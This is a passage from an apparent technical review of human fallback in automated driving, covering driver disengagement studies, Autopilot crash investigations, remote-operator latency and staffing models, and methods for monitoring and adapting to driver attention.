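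*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes volunteers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two later month-long studies that IIHS ran with MIT. Volvo drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. Some drivers showed this tendency more as the month went on, while others were more distracted from the start.

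The Tesla study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. According to the news report *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*, they drove over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They took about three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

Over the month, drivers responded to the warnings faster, but they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. They had learned when they needed to nudge the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that. Responding quickly to a warning doesn't show that a driver would notice a failure that came without one.

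The samples were small, and the studies measured behaviour rather than crashes, but they show that the same driver can become less attentive within weeks, which a single laboratory session would miss. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* also found that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take control.

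The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, when it closed an investigation that had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of the 467 crashes it analysed in detail, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more.

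NHTSA concluded that Tesla's controls on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen these controls, but after further crashes NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough. In October 2024, it also began investigating Full Self-Driving after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

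These figures show that inattentive supervision causes serious crashes, including some where the driver had far longer to respond than the Gothenburg drivers did. Nobody can work out from them how often this happens, because the number of similar hazards that drivers noticed in time is unknown.

The systems have improved considerably since then, but the concern remains. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, reporting on a September 2026 *New York Times* article, quotes Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests new car technology. He praised Tesla's progress but warned that its system would get something wrong after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. If a car made one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, its driver would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 to limit uncaught mistakes to one per million miles.

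A driver can also mistakenly believe that the automation is on. Carscoops describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Full Self-Driving for years. He bent down to pick up his phone, thinking the system was on, but it was off and the car veered into oncoming traffic. He suffered broken bones and a concussion. A supervisor therefore has to notice whether the automation is on, as well as how well it is driving.

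## Can a remote operator stand behind many vehicles?

A robotaxi has nobody on board who could take over driving, but the company running it has remote staff who can look through its cameras. Most cars need no help most of the time, so one person might be able to assist dozens.

A remote operator's role in safety depends on whether they can drive the vehicle. A remote driver, who steers and brakes over a network, can serve as the backup controller. A remote assistant only gives advice while the vehicle keeps control, so a safety proof must also cover what the vehicle does after it asks for help.

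### What remote staff may do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Aurora's remote staff can't drive a truck, and if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to keep safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' replies, which Markey's office published together, with the delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

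| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms usually, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | None |
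| Waymo | Give advice | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff abroad |
| Zoox | Give guidance, such as a suggested path | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's staff may start driving a car remotely only when it is at or near a standstill, to move it if it is stuck in a bad place. Specially trained Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had done so only in training. None of the seven companies described a remote driver who would rescue a car travelling at normal speed.

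*Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* describes remote driving as a possible fail-safe for a Level 4 vehicle that has left the area it was designed for. But a Level 4 system is supposed to reach safety without a person. A vehicle that needed a remote driver for this would be closer to Level 3, with the remote driver as its fallback user.

### Driving through a delay

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay in driving a Kia Soul remotely over a 5G network. An event in front of the camera appeared on the driver's screen 202 milliseconds later on average. A signal took 47 milliseconds to travel over the network and back.

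If the network delay is the same in both directions, it accounts for only about 24 of the 202 milliseconds. Most of the rest presumably comes from capturing, compressing and displaying the video, so a faster network alone would not help much. The driver's command would take another 24 milliseconds to reach the car, for a total delay of about 226 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 6.3 metres in that time.

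This delay is short compared with the 2.72 seconds that drivers in a car take on average to resume control, but it matters more once a remote driver is steering. A remote driver who corrects a drift sees no effect for about a quarter of a second, may turn the wheel further in the meantime, and then has to correct the overshoot.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and others as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has identified what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 8.7 metres at 65 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit is a sensible precaution.

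Remote drivers also make mistakes that experience may reduce. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver inside the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. With experience, remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly. The cases don't show how often remote drivers fail, because the sample contains only failures. But a robotaxi without a safety driver lacks the human backup that these cars had.

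### Losing the connection

The average delay is a poor guide to the worst moments. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites earlier work on commercial 5G networks that highlighted how much the longest delays vary. May Mobility's worst-case delay is about four times its usual one, and sometimes a connection fails completely.

If a car cannot reach its remote driver on one request in 1,000, that adds 0.001 to the bound on the probability of a failed handover, as much as one driver in 1,000 responding too late. Failures to connect may also cluster when the car most needs help, such as in a tunnel or during a storm.

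Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro told Markey that their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state if they lose the connection. This is the right design, but it means the remote person is not what keeps the vehicle safe.

### Understanding a scene on a screen

A person in the car may already be watching the road when the request comes, but a remote operator who waits for requests has seen nothing of the drive. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* that such an operator has to build a mental model of the scene from a video feed on a monitor.

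*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* collects several measurements of how long this might take:

- People who watched videos of a three-lane road needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce where the other vehicles were.
- They needed 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the others were going relative to their own car.
- Drivers took around 8 seconds to become aware of hidden or developing hazards.
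- In simulated scenarios, people took around 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over the driving.

None of these people were remote operators, so the figures are only a rough guide. Feeling safe enough to drive is also a stricter test than making a first steering or braking input, and people under pressure would probably act sooner. Still, a car at 100 km/h covers 333 metres in 12 seconds.

The takeover time of a remote driver has three parts:

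T = W + U + L

The time a remote takeover needs is W + U + L, where W is the wait for a free operator, U is the time the operator needs to understand the scene and act, and L is the connection delay. If an operator is free at once and U is 12 seconds, an L of 0.226 seconds is less than 2% of the total. Better networks would make remote steering easier but would hardly shorten the takeover.

According to the same paper, BSI's guidelines require a remote operator to be as safe as a human safety driver taking manual control, with the same awareness and response time. An operator would probably have to watch one vehicle continuously to respond as quickly as a safety driver who is already watching the road, which would lose the advantage of sharing operators between vehicles.

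### Asking people before the danger arrives

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) agree in *Beyond safety drivers* that a single remote driver is too slow for sudden dangers, because the network adds delay and the driver needs time to understand the scene. They propose that the car predict 10 to 30 seconds ahead when it may need help. A control centre would then simulate several ways the situation could develop, show them to several people, and send their answers to the car. If one of these situations occurred, the car could use the stored answer immediately.

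This would partly remove the obstacle to using people as the backup in the black-box version of Simplex, because they would decide early enough for the car to check their decisions. But the stored answers cover only the situations the centre simulated, and the very fast responses that Hampshire and colleagues cite come from simple laboratory tasks.

They suggest that a remote system might have prevented the Tempe crash by using the 4.7 seconds between the first detection of the woman and the decision to brake. One operator probably could not have done so, because people need 7 seconds or more to take in the layout of a road. Stored answers might have been fast enough, but only if the centre had simulated a pedestrian crossing there.

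The method also needs more people. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) point out that each request creates a batch of tasks, and that larger batches make the system safer because they cover more possibilities. One car may therefore occupy many people for a few seconds instead of one person for a minute.

### How many vehicles can one person serve?

Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person spends on it each time it needs attention. The estimate is

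fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

If a car drives for 29 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, the fan-out is (1 + 29) / 1, or 30 cars. If each request takes two minutes, the fan-out falls to 15.5. If someone drives the car remotely all the time, neglect tolerance is close to zero and the fan-out is about one.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort grows with the number of robots. The person has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and express that plan as a command. They think the need to understand each new situation is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can operate, however capable the robots are. Better automation could therefore reduce the number of requests for help without making the remaining ones quicker to handle.

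Their estimate also measures effectiveness, not safety. In their example, a robot that meets an obstacle stops and waits, losing only time. A car that needs someone to steer within ten seconds can't wait, even if it needs help only once a month.

### When requests coincide

With a fan-out of 30, ten operators could in theory serve 300 cars, but they would have no spare time, and requests arrive unevenly. There would be 15 requests in some minutes and five in others, and operators can't use idle time from a quiet minute to handle requests in a busy one.

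A formula called Erlang C, which Hampshire and colleagues apply to remote centres, gives the probability of waiting when requests arrive independently at random and handling times vary around an average. Let q be the average number of requests per minute times the average minutes per request, which is 10 for this fleet. Let C be the number of operators. First calculate B, the share of requests that would find every operator busy if nobody could queue, by starting from B₀ = 1 and repeating

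Bₙ = qBₙ₋₁ / (n + qBₙ₋₁)

until n reaches C. Then, for C greater than q and an average handling time s,

P(wait) = B / (1 − (q/C)(1 − B))

P(wait longer than w) = P(wait) × e^(−(C − q)w/s)

| Operators for 300 cars | Requests that wait | Requests that wait over 10 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 58% | 41 s |
| 12 | 45% | 32% | 13 s |
| 15 | 10% | 4.4% | 1.2 s |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.02 s |

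One extra operator is far too few, but with 15, most cars get help immediately. With 30 operators, or one for every ten cars, fewer than one request in 100 million would wait more than ten seconds, provided the requests are independent.

A power cut that switches off the traffic lights in part of a city breaks this assumption. Suppose 100 of the 300 cars send a request for help at the same moment, all 30 operators are free, and each request takes a minute to handle. The operators answer 30 cars at once, another 30 after one minute, another 30 after two, and the last ten after three, so 70 cars wait at least a minute.

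One such event a year would account for nearly all of the centre's long waits. A fleet making ten requests a minute around the clock makes about 5.3 million a year, so 70 long waits amount to one request in 75,000. That is more than 1,000 times the rate the formula gives. In practice the event could be worse, because ordinary requests would continue, confusing junctions would take longer to handle, and the power cut might also affect the mobile network.

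Hampshire and colleagues recognise that requests for help cluster. If a fallen tree blocks a road, the cars behind the first one will need help for the same reason. For the New York area, they estimate that a centre would need 103 remote drivers at peak times if requests were independent, 111 if they came in bursts and 122 if they were highly bursty. These increases allow for moderate clustering, but not for a third of the fleet requesting help at once.

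Cars that run the same software are especially likely to need help at the same time, because they have trouble with the same situations. A company could hire enough staff for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and can add more, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. These measures should prevent a gradual overload, but not necessarily a sudden one, such as after a power cut, when the cars are already on the road.

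### What the companies disclosed

Waymo has given the most detailed staffing figures. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The number of moving cars per available person was probably lower, because not every vehicle is in service at once and some staff deal with collisions and emergency services.

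Staffing also limits how much help each ride can receive. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo reported over 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Staff therefore had at most about 106 seconds per ride, or 11 seconds per mile. Nobody was continuously supervising these cars, but staff could still have helped quite often.

Waymo's staff also cover far fewer miles per person than the model by Hampshire and colleagues predicts. In the model, driverless cars make up 10% of traffic and need help once every 11,000 miles, for ten minutes each time. For New York, the model predicts about 91 million driverless miles a year per remote driver, compared with about 3 million per person on duty at Waymo. The comparison is rough, partly because Waymo's staff also do things like checking whether a car is clean, but it suggests the model was too optimistic for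 the robotaxis of early 2026.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo also withheld its official operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around these obstacles, but we can't tell from these shares whether the total number of interactions fell.

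Waymo told Markey that the average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time staff take to review the scene. It also said the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. Answering a narrow question can take less time than understanding a whole scene, so this is consistent with the slower laboratory times. But as with drivers in the car, the average doesn't show how long the slowest answers take.

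### Incidents involving remote staff

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. There was no crash. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

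The car was stationary and safe when it requested help, so the human's answer made the situation more dangerous. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus. Although the mistake was therefore not unusual for a person, a backup is supposed to be more trustworthy than the system it backs up.

The companies all told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. That safeguard may work well for a suggested path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way. It is weaker for a question of fact, because a car that can't tell whether the signals are active has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

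Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the remote assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. According to NTSB, the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, not at one of Waymo's overseas centres. A split-second delay seems unlikely to explain a wrong answer about a stationary bus, but NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Remote staff can help after a crash even when they could not have prevented it. When a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries. Waymo told Markey that it leaves avoiding collisions in real time to the car, and that its requests for remote help are not designed for that purpose.

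On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote staff. He was also preparing legislation on where these staff work, what qualifications they need, how much connection delay is allowed and what companies must report.

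## Can warnings, monitoring and training make the person dependable?

Engineers can try to make the driver in the car more dependable instead of moving the fallback to a control centre. The driver can respond to a takeover request too late, respond in time but drive badly, or fail to notice a silent failure. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a louder chime doesn't help when the automation fails without sounding it.

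### Better takeover requests

A dashboard message works only if the driver looks at it, whereas sound and vibration also reach a driver who is looking at a phone. Zhang and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual-only request or none. In their model, sound shortens the average takeover time by 19%. For a driver holding a phone in a Level 3 car, in an urgent situation with no other traffic, the predicted time falls from about 3.4 seconds to 2.7, so a car at 130 km/h travels 23 metres less before the driver takes over.

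That reduction in late responses is worthwhile, but it is an average, and the slowest drivers may gain much less. Even with a warning sound, drivers in the napping experiment by Tomzig and colleagues took more than 16 seconds on average to respond.

When a handover is predictable well in advance, the car can split its request into stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this for motorway exits with 32 people in a simulator. The car first gave information, then a warning and finally a command, using speech, moving images or both. Drivers who got the staged requests looked at the road sooner, took over sooner and reported less mental workload than drivers who got a single request.

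The benefit was especially large for drivers who waited for the command before starting to take over. This is encouraging, because those drivers are presumably among the slower ones. But an experiment with 32 people is too small to show what happens to the slowest driver in 1,000, and a car can issue its requests in stages only for takeovers it can predict.

For less predictable situations, a car could give a preparatory alert when it becomes uncertain, before it needs the driver to act. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) tested this in an online simulation with 60 people. With the alert, participants felt better prepared and better understood why they had to take over. The alert helped only modestly in getting them to switch away from a distracting task.

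These are mostly ratings, and people can feel better prepared without being so. Feng notes that drivers may rate the information in a takeover request more highly without becoming more aware of the situation. Feng also discusses cars that talk with the driver. In one test-track study, conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it remains unclear whether they took over better. Talking also takes time. A four-second question and answer would use 40% of a ten-second time budget.

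### What can a camera tell about the driver?

ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification for partial automation, divides driver readiness into three parts:

- **Availability** covers the basic requirements for taking over, such as being alert and physically able to act.
- **Engagement** is how the driver carries out the remaining part of the driving task, such as watching the road.
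- **Intention to intervene** is how the driver decides to act.

A camera can measure the angle of the driver's head and eyes, and software can infer from this whether the driver is looking at the road. Long blinks and closed eyes suggest drowsiness. These measurements give some evidence about availability and engagement, but very little about intention. Nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle in Gothenburg would have passed a gaze check.

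A driver's mind can also wander while their eyes stay on the road. ISO cites a study of hospital patients in which mind wandering contributed to 17% of the crashes the patients caused and 9% of those they did not cause. These figures are rough because the patients reported from memory after a crash, and they don't show whether automation makes mind wandering worse.

Monitoring can improve safety only if the car responds usefully to what it detects. ISO describes a typical sequence in American cars with hands-off Level 2 systems. The car first alerts a driver who has looked away for too long. If the driver doesn't look back, it signals the driver to hold the wheel as well. If the driver still doesn't respond, the alerts intensify, and the car may brake to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. The driver then can't use the system again until the car has been restarted.

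Monitoring that alerts drivers when they look away can help them notice problems by bringing their eyes back to the road. In a Level 3 car, similar monitoring could reduce late responses by waking a drowsy driver before the car needs to hand over control. But monitoring may improve compliance with the alerts more than attention to the road, as with the Tesla drivers who learned when to nudge the wheel.

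Holding the wheel seems to help with steering faults, although it did not prevent the crashes in Gothenburg. In one experiment that ISO describes, the steering suddenly applied the wrong force. Drivers with their hands off the wheel steered too much or the wrong way and left their lane more often, while those with one hand on it recovered much better.

### How often does monitoring get it wrong?

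Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, report the accuracy of DeepTake, a neural network that uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating of the hands and data from the car to predict how a driver would respond to a takeover request. Its predictions were 96% accurate for whether drivers would respond, 93% for how quickly, and 83% for how well they would then drive. The eye movements came from special glasses and the other body measurements from a smartwatch, so a system with only a dashboard camera might do worse.

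What 96% accuracy means in practice depends on how many drivers are unresponsive. Suppose one driver in 100 would not respond, and the network is right 96% of the time about both responsive and unresponsive drivers. In 10,000 handovers, it would miss four of the 100 unresponsive drivers. If the car stopped safely for the other 96, late responses would fall from 1% to 0.04% of handovers.

But the network would also wrongly flag 396 of the 9,900 drivers who would have responded. About four in five of the resulting stops would therefore be unnecessary, and stopping on a motorway can itself be dangerous. A manufacturer could raise the threshold to avoid these stops, but the network would then miss more of the unresponsive drivers.

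A network trained on unprompted glances could overestimate how ready a driver is when the driver looks up only because of a chime. Feng recommends testing such networks on new kinds of prompt as well as on new drivers.

### How long does practice last?

Practice can reduce both late responses and poor driving. Drivers respond one second faster in their second takeover than in their first, which is among the larger effects in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Drivers also steer more steadily after several takeovers.

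These gains appeared within single experiments, so they don't show how well a driver would do after a month without a takeover. There is indirect evidence from the Boeing 747 pilots, who had more trouble with the thinking than with the manual control. If drivers are similar, they may remember how to steer round an obstacle for much longer than how to work out quickly what is wrong.

Drivers may not get enough practice from ordinary use. Someone who uses automation for 300 hours a year and takes over once every ten hours will take over 30 times a year. If the system improves and hands over only once every 100 hours, that falls to three. Most of these takeovers would probably be routine, such as at a motorway exit, so even a frequent user might never practise an emergency takeover.

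Bainbridge proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, which would be easy to adapt for drivers. A car could prompt its driver to take over on a quiet, straight road once a week. This would keep the sequence of actions familiar, and simulator sessions could add practice in emergencies. Testing drivers again six months later would be worthwhile, because the benefit matters only if it lasts until they need it.

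Training drivers to catch silent failures is harder. More than a quarter of the Gothenburg drivers crashed even though the experimenters had warned them about the car's limits. Experiencing a system's mistakes may work better than a warning, as it did for the Tesla driver who learned to take over before the crest of a hill. But a driver who sees a failure in training and then makes 500 trips without one will probably come to expect the system to work.

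### Adapting the time budget to the driver

A fixed time budget gives a driver who is watching the road as much time as one who is holding a phone. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, propose setting it separately for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

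The takeover buffer is the time left once the driver has resumed control. Part of it is a safety buffer, in which the driver brakes or changes lanes. The rest is a comfort buffer, in which the driver no longer has to do anything to avoid the hazard.

Liang and colleagues looked for a suitable buffer in a simulator experiment in Delft. It had the same design as the experiment on situation awareness and spare capacity, including the fixed time budget of seven seconds. After each takeover, the drivers indicated how much more or less time they would have liked, on a scale from −10 to +10 seconds.

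Every driver avoided a crash, but they generally wanted more than seven seconds of warning. Those who had taken over quickly typically wanted a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30 seconds. The proposed rule therefore adds the longer buffer if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and the shorter one otherwise.

| Predicted takeover time | Buffer | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
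| 2.0 s | 6.35 s | 8.35 s |
| 3.0 s | 6.35 s | 9.35 s |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s |
| 4.2 s | 5.30 s | 9.50 s |
| 6.0 s | 5.30 s | 11.30 s |

For takeover times around three seconds, the rule oddly gives a driver who is predicted to be a tenth of a second slower a time budget almost a second shorter. Liang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the preferences that avoids this. It sets the budget at 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, which gives 8.72 seconds for a three-second takeover and 8.81 for one of 3.1 seconds.

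On average, the rule's budgets differed from what drivers wanted by 13% less than a fixed seven-second budget did. This is weak evidence for adapting the budget, because drivers wanted more than seven seconds and a fixed budget of nine might also have done better. The researchers also seem to have tested the rule on the same drivers whose preferences they used to create it. None of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would reduce late responses or crashes.

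Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds braked more gently and stayed further from the obstacle than those with short buffers. But the time budget was always seven seconds, so drivers with buffers of five to six seconds were those who took over within one or two. They may have done well because they were more capable or had less traffic around them, not because they had more time left.

The method also depends on predicting takeover time well. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis on the same research, found that how much spare capacity drivers felt they had helped predict takeover time, while detailed driver profiles added little. A car can't easily measure that feeling before it issues a request, so it would have to estimate spare capacity from something else, such as traffic and the driver's current task.

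If T̂ is the predicted takeover time and b is the buffer, a driver is late when

T − T̂ > b

Engineers therefore need to know how wrong the prediction can be. Among awake drivers, errors of more than 5.3 seconds may be rare. But if the car mistakes a sleeping driver for one resting with closed eyes, the prediction could be wrong by more than a minute. Liang and colleagues intend the method mainly for situations that aren't urgent, because there is no time to add a buffer when another car suddenly cuts in.

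### Returning control gradually

In most takeovers, the driver goes from no control to full control at once. With shared control, the driver and the automation steer together for a few seconds while the automation gradually reduces its input. This is meant to reduce poor driving just after a takeover, while the driver is still getting used to the car and the road.

*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) models the takeover as a game between the driver and the automation. Each tries to keep the car on a planned path without too much steering effort. The driver's share of authority, α, determines how strongly each tries to correct errors. It ranges from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where the driver does.

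The share could simply rise steadily over time, but Shehmar and colleagues make it depend on how well the car is following the path:

α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁e₁ + k₂e₂, 1)

Here e₁ is the car's distance from the path, e₂ is the error in its direction, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system reacts. A driver who follows the path perfectly gets half the authority. If k₁ were 0.25 per metre, a driver whose car pointed the right way would get a quarter of the authority at one metre off the path and none at two metres.

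Researchers tested several ways of returning control to the driver in simulated lane changes at 120 km/h, with a five-second transition. In a double lane change, sharing control equally reduced a combined measure of path error, instability and steering by about 11% compared with a sudden handover. An adaptive method did best. In a single lane change, it also reduced the range of one simulated driver's steering input by more than half.

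Shehmar and colleagues recorded ten people aged 23 to 32 following a set path in a driving simulator, and used the recordings to build mathematical models of these drivers. Nobody took over from automation in these tests, and the modelled drivers knew the correct path throughout. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may not know it, and could steer against the automation.

Shared control also requires the automation to have identified the correct path. That is reasonable to expect in a planned handover at an exit, but less so when the car is handing over because it can't interpret the scene. If police are directing traffic onto the hard shoulder and the automation is steering to stay in its lane, shared control would make it harder for the driver to move onto the shoulder.

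The tested method also ends the transition at a fixed time and gives the driver full authority regardless of how well they are doing. A driver two metres off the path could therefore go from no authority to full authority in an instant. The automation could instead keep helping until the driver was steering well, but engineers would then have to prove it safe for however long that took.

### A controller for the driver's attention

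Alerts can restore a driver's attention, but frequent alerts are annoying, and slowing the car makes the journey longer. To balance these effects, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) designed a controller that decides when to alert the driver and when to slow a car with automated lane keeping. They used formal methods, which derive a system's properties mathematically from a model.

Their model classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, based on DeepTake's predictions and the car's speed. When a small change in the sensor data could change a prediction, the system is meant to treat the driver as less attentive.

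The driver moves between levels at random, at rates that depend on the alerts in use and the speed of the car. Mathematicians call this a continuous-time Markov chain. If the total rate of leaving a level is λ, the chance of leaving it within time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

For example, if drivers stay attentive for ten minutes on average, λ is 0.1 per minute, and the chance that a driver's attention lapses within five minutes is 39%.

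The controller can switch two alerts on or off and choose between two speeds, which gives eight settings. When the driver is attentive, it turns the alerts off and drives at normal speed. Otherwise, it looks up the next setting based on the driver's level of attention and the current setting. For instance, if a semi-attentive driver doesn't respond to a light, the controller might add a chime, and if the driver becomes inattentive, it might also slow the car. A timer allows the controller to try another setting if the driver's attention doesn't improve.

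The controller needs one such rule for each combination of the two levels below attentive and the eight current settings. That makes 16 rules with eight options each, so there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. A genetic algorithm searches them by repeatedly combining and altering the best ones found so far. For each candidate, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected risk, annoyance and progress over a four-hour drive.

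The search took 99 seconds on a desktop computer and produced a set of controllers with different trade-offs, such as less risk in exchange for more alerts. Calinescu and colleagues can guarantee that each controller has the calculated expected values if the driver behaves like the model.

An expected value is an average over many trips, so it doesn't limit the risk on any single trip. A controller with an expected risk of 1 might produce a risk of 1 on every trip, or no risk on 99 trips and a risk of 100 on the last. The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly a driver will respond to a particular takeover request.

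The model also omits fatigue and the vigilance decrement, so an attentive driver in it is as likely to lose attention in the first five minutes as after three hours. Designers could add both, but they would need data on how fast drivers lose attention under every combination of alerts and speeds. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are hard to determine and suggest estimating them from experiments or recordings of cars in use.

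The controller does not rely on the driver for safety, because the car can always stop by itself. DeepTake's accuracy is therefore considered sufficient, since a mistake about the driver should lead to an unnecessary alert or stop instead of a crash. The controller is meant to make such stops rarer.

### Allowing for the network's mistakes

A later method allows for the neural network sometimes being wrong about the driver. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, measured how often the network mistook each level of attentiveness for another, and put these error rates into the model. They also checked whether the network was at least 80% confident in each prediction and whether small changes in the data would alter it. Predictions that passed these checks were much more likely to be correct, so the controller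 could respond differently to those that failed.

The controller had to keep the expected risk and annoyance over a 45-minute trip below set limits. None of the controllers designed as if the network were always right met both limits. The confidence check brought the results much closer to what a perfect network would have achieved.

The error rates came from people in a driving simulator, and the guarantee holds only if the network makes mistakes equally often on the road. An average error rate can also hide repeated errors about the same driver. If a network misjudges one driver in 20 on every trip because of their glasses, the low average does little to protect that driver.

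### Predicting unsafe behaviour

Another approach is to predict what the person and the car will do over the next few seconds and intervene if that looks unsafe. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (AAAI 2025). They tested it mainly on simulated diabetes patients, but also on simulated drivers following another car.

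A neural network makes each prediction 30 times, with different connections randomly switched off each time. The spread of the predictions gives a range of likely values at each moment. The monitor calculates how far the best and worst values in that range are from breaking a safety requirement.

In the driving test, the car's acceleration had to stay between −6 and 6 metres per second squared. If the predicted range at some moment is −7 to −3, then −7 breaks the lower limit by 1 and −3 satisfies it by 3. The monitor reports the interval [−1, 3], and the car can start to brake more smoothly. Dong and colleagues prove that if the lower number stays positive throughout the prediction, every path within the predicted range meets the requirement.

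| Simulated driver | Average warning, ordinary monitor | Average warning, new monitor | Hazards, ordinary controller | Hazards, adapted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.13 s | 1.70 s | 4.88 | 0.51 |
| Aggressive | 0.45 s | 1.50 s | 4.18 | 0.52 |

A "hazard" here means braking or accelerating too hard, and the last two columns give averages from the simulations. Hazards fell by almost 90%, but 1.7 seconds is less than drivers take on average to resume control, so this kind of warning is more useful to an automatic controller than to a person.

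The proof holds only while the car stays within the predicted range, and the real car may leave it. Dong and colleagues used a 95% range at each of 20 steps covering two seconds. If the range were accurate and misses at different steps were independent, the car would stay within it for all 20 steps only 36% of the time. Misses probably tend to occur together, which would raise the figure, but it could still be well below 95%. The simulated drivers were also computer programs with a cautious or aggressive style, and neither style simulated a driver falling asleep.

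### When the driver doesn't fit the model

All these guarantees depend on a model of the driver, and the chance that the model is wrong limits how much they can promise. Let M be the event that a driver behaves as the model allows. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure, given M) + P(not M)

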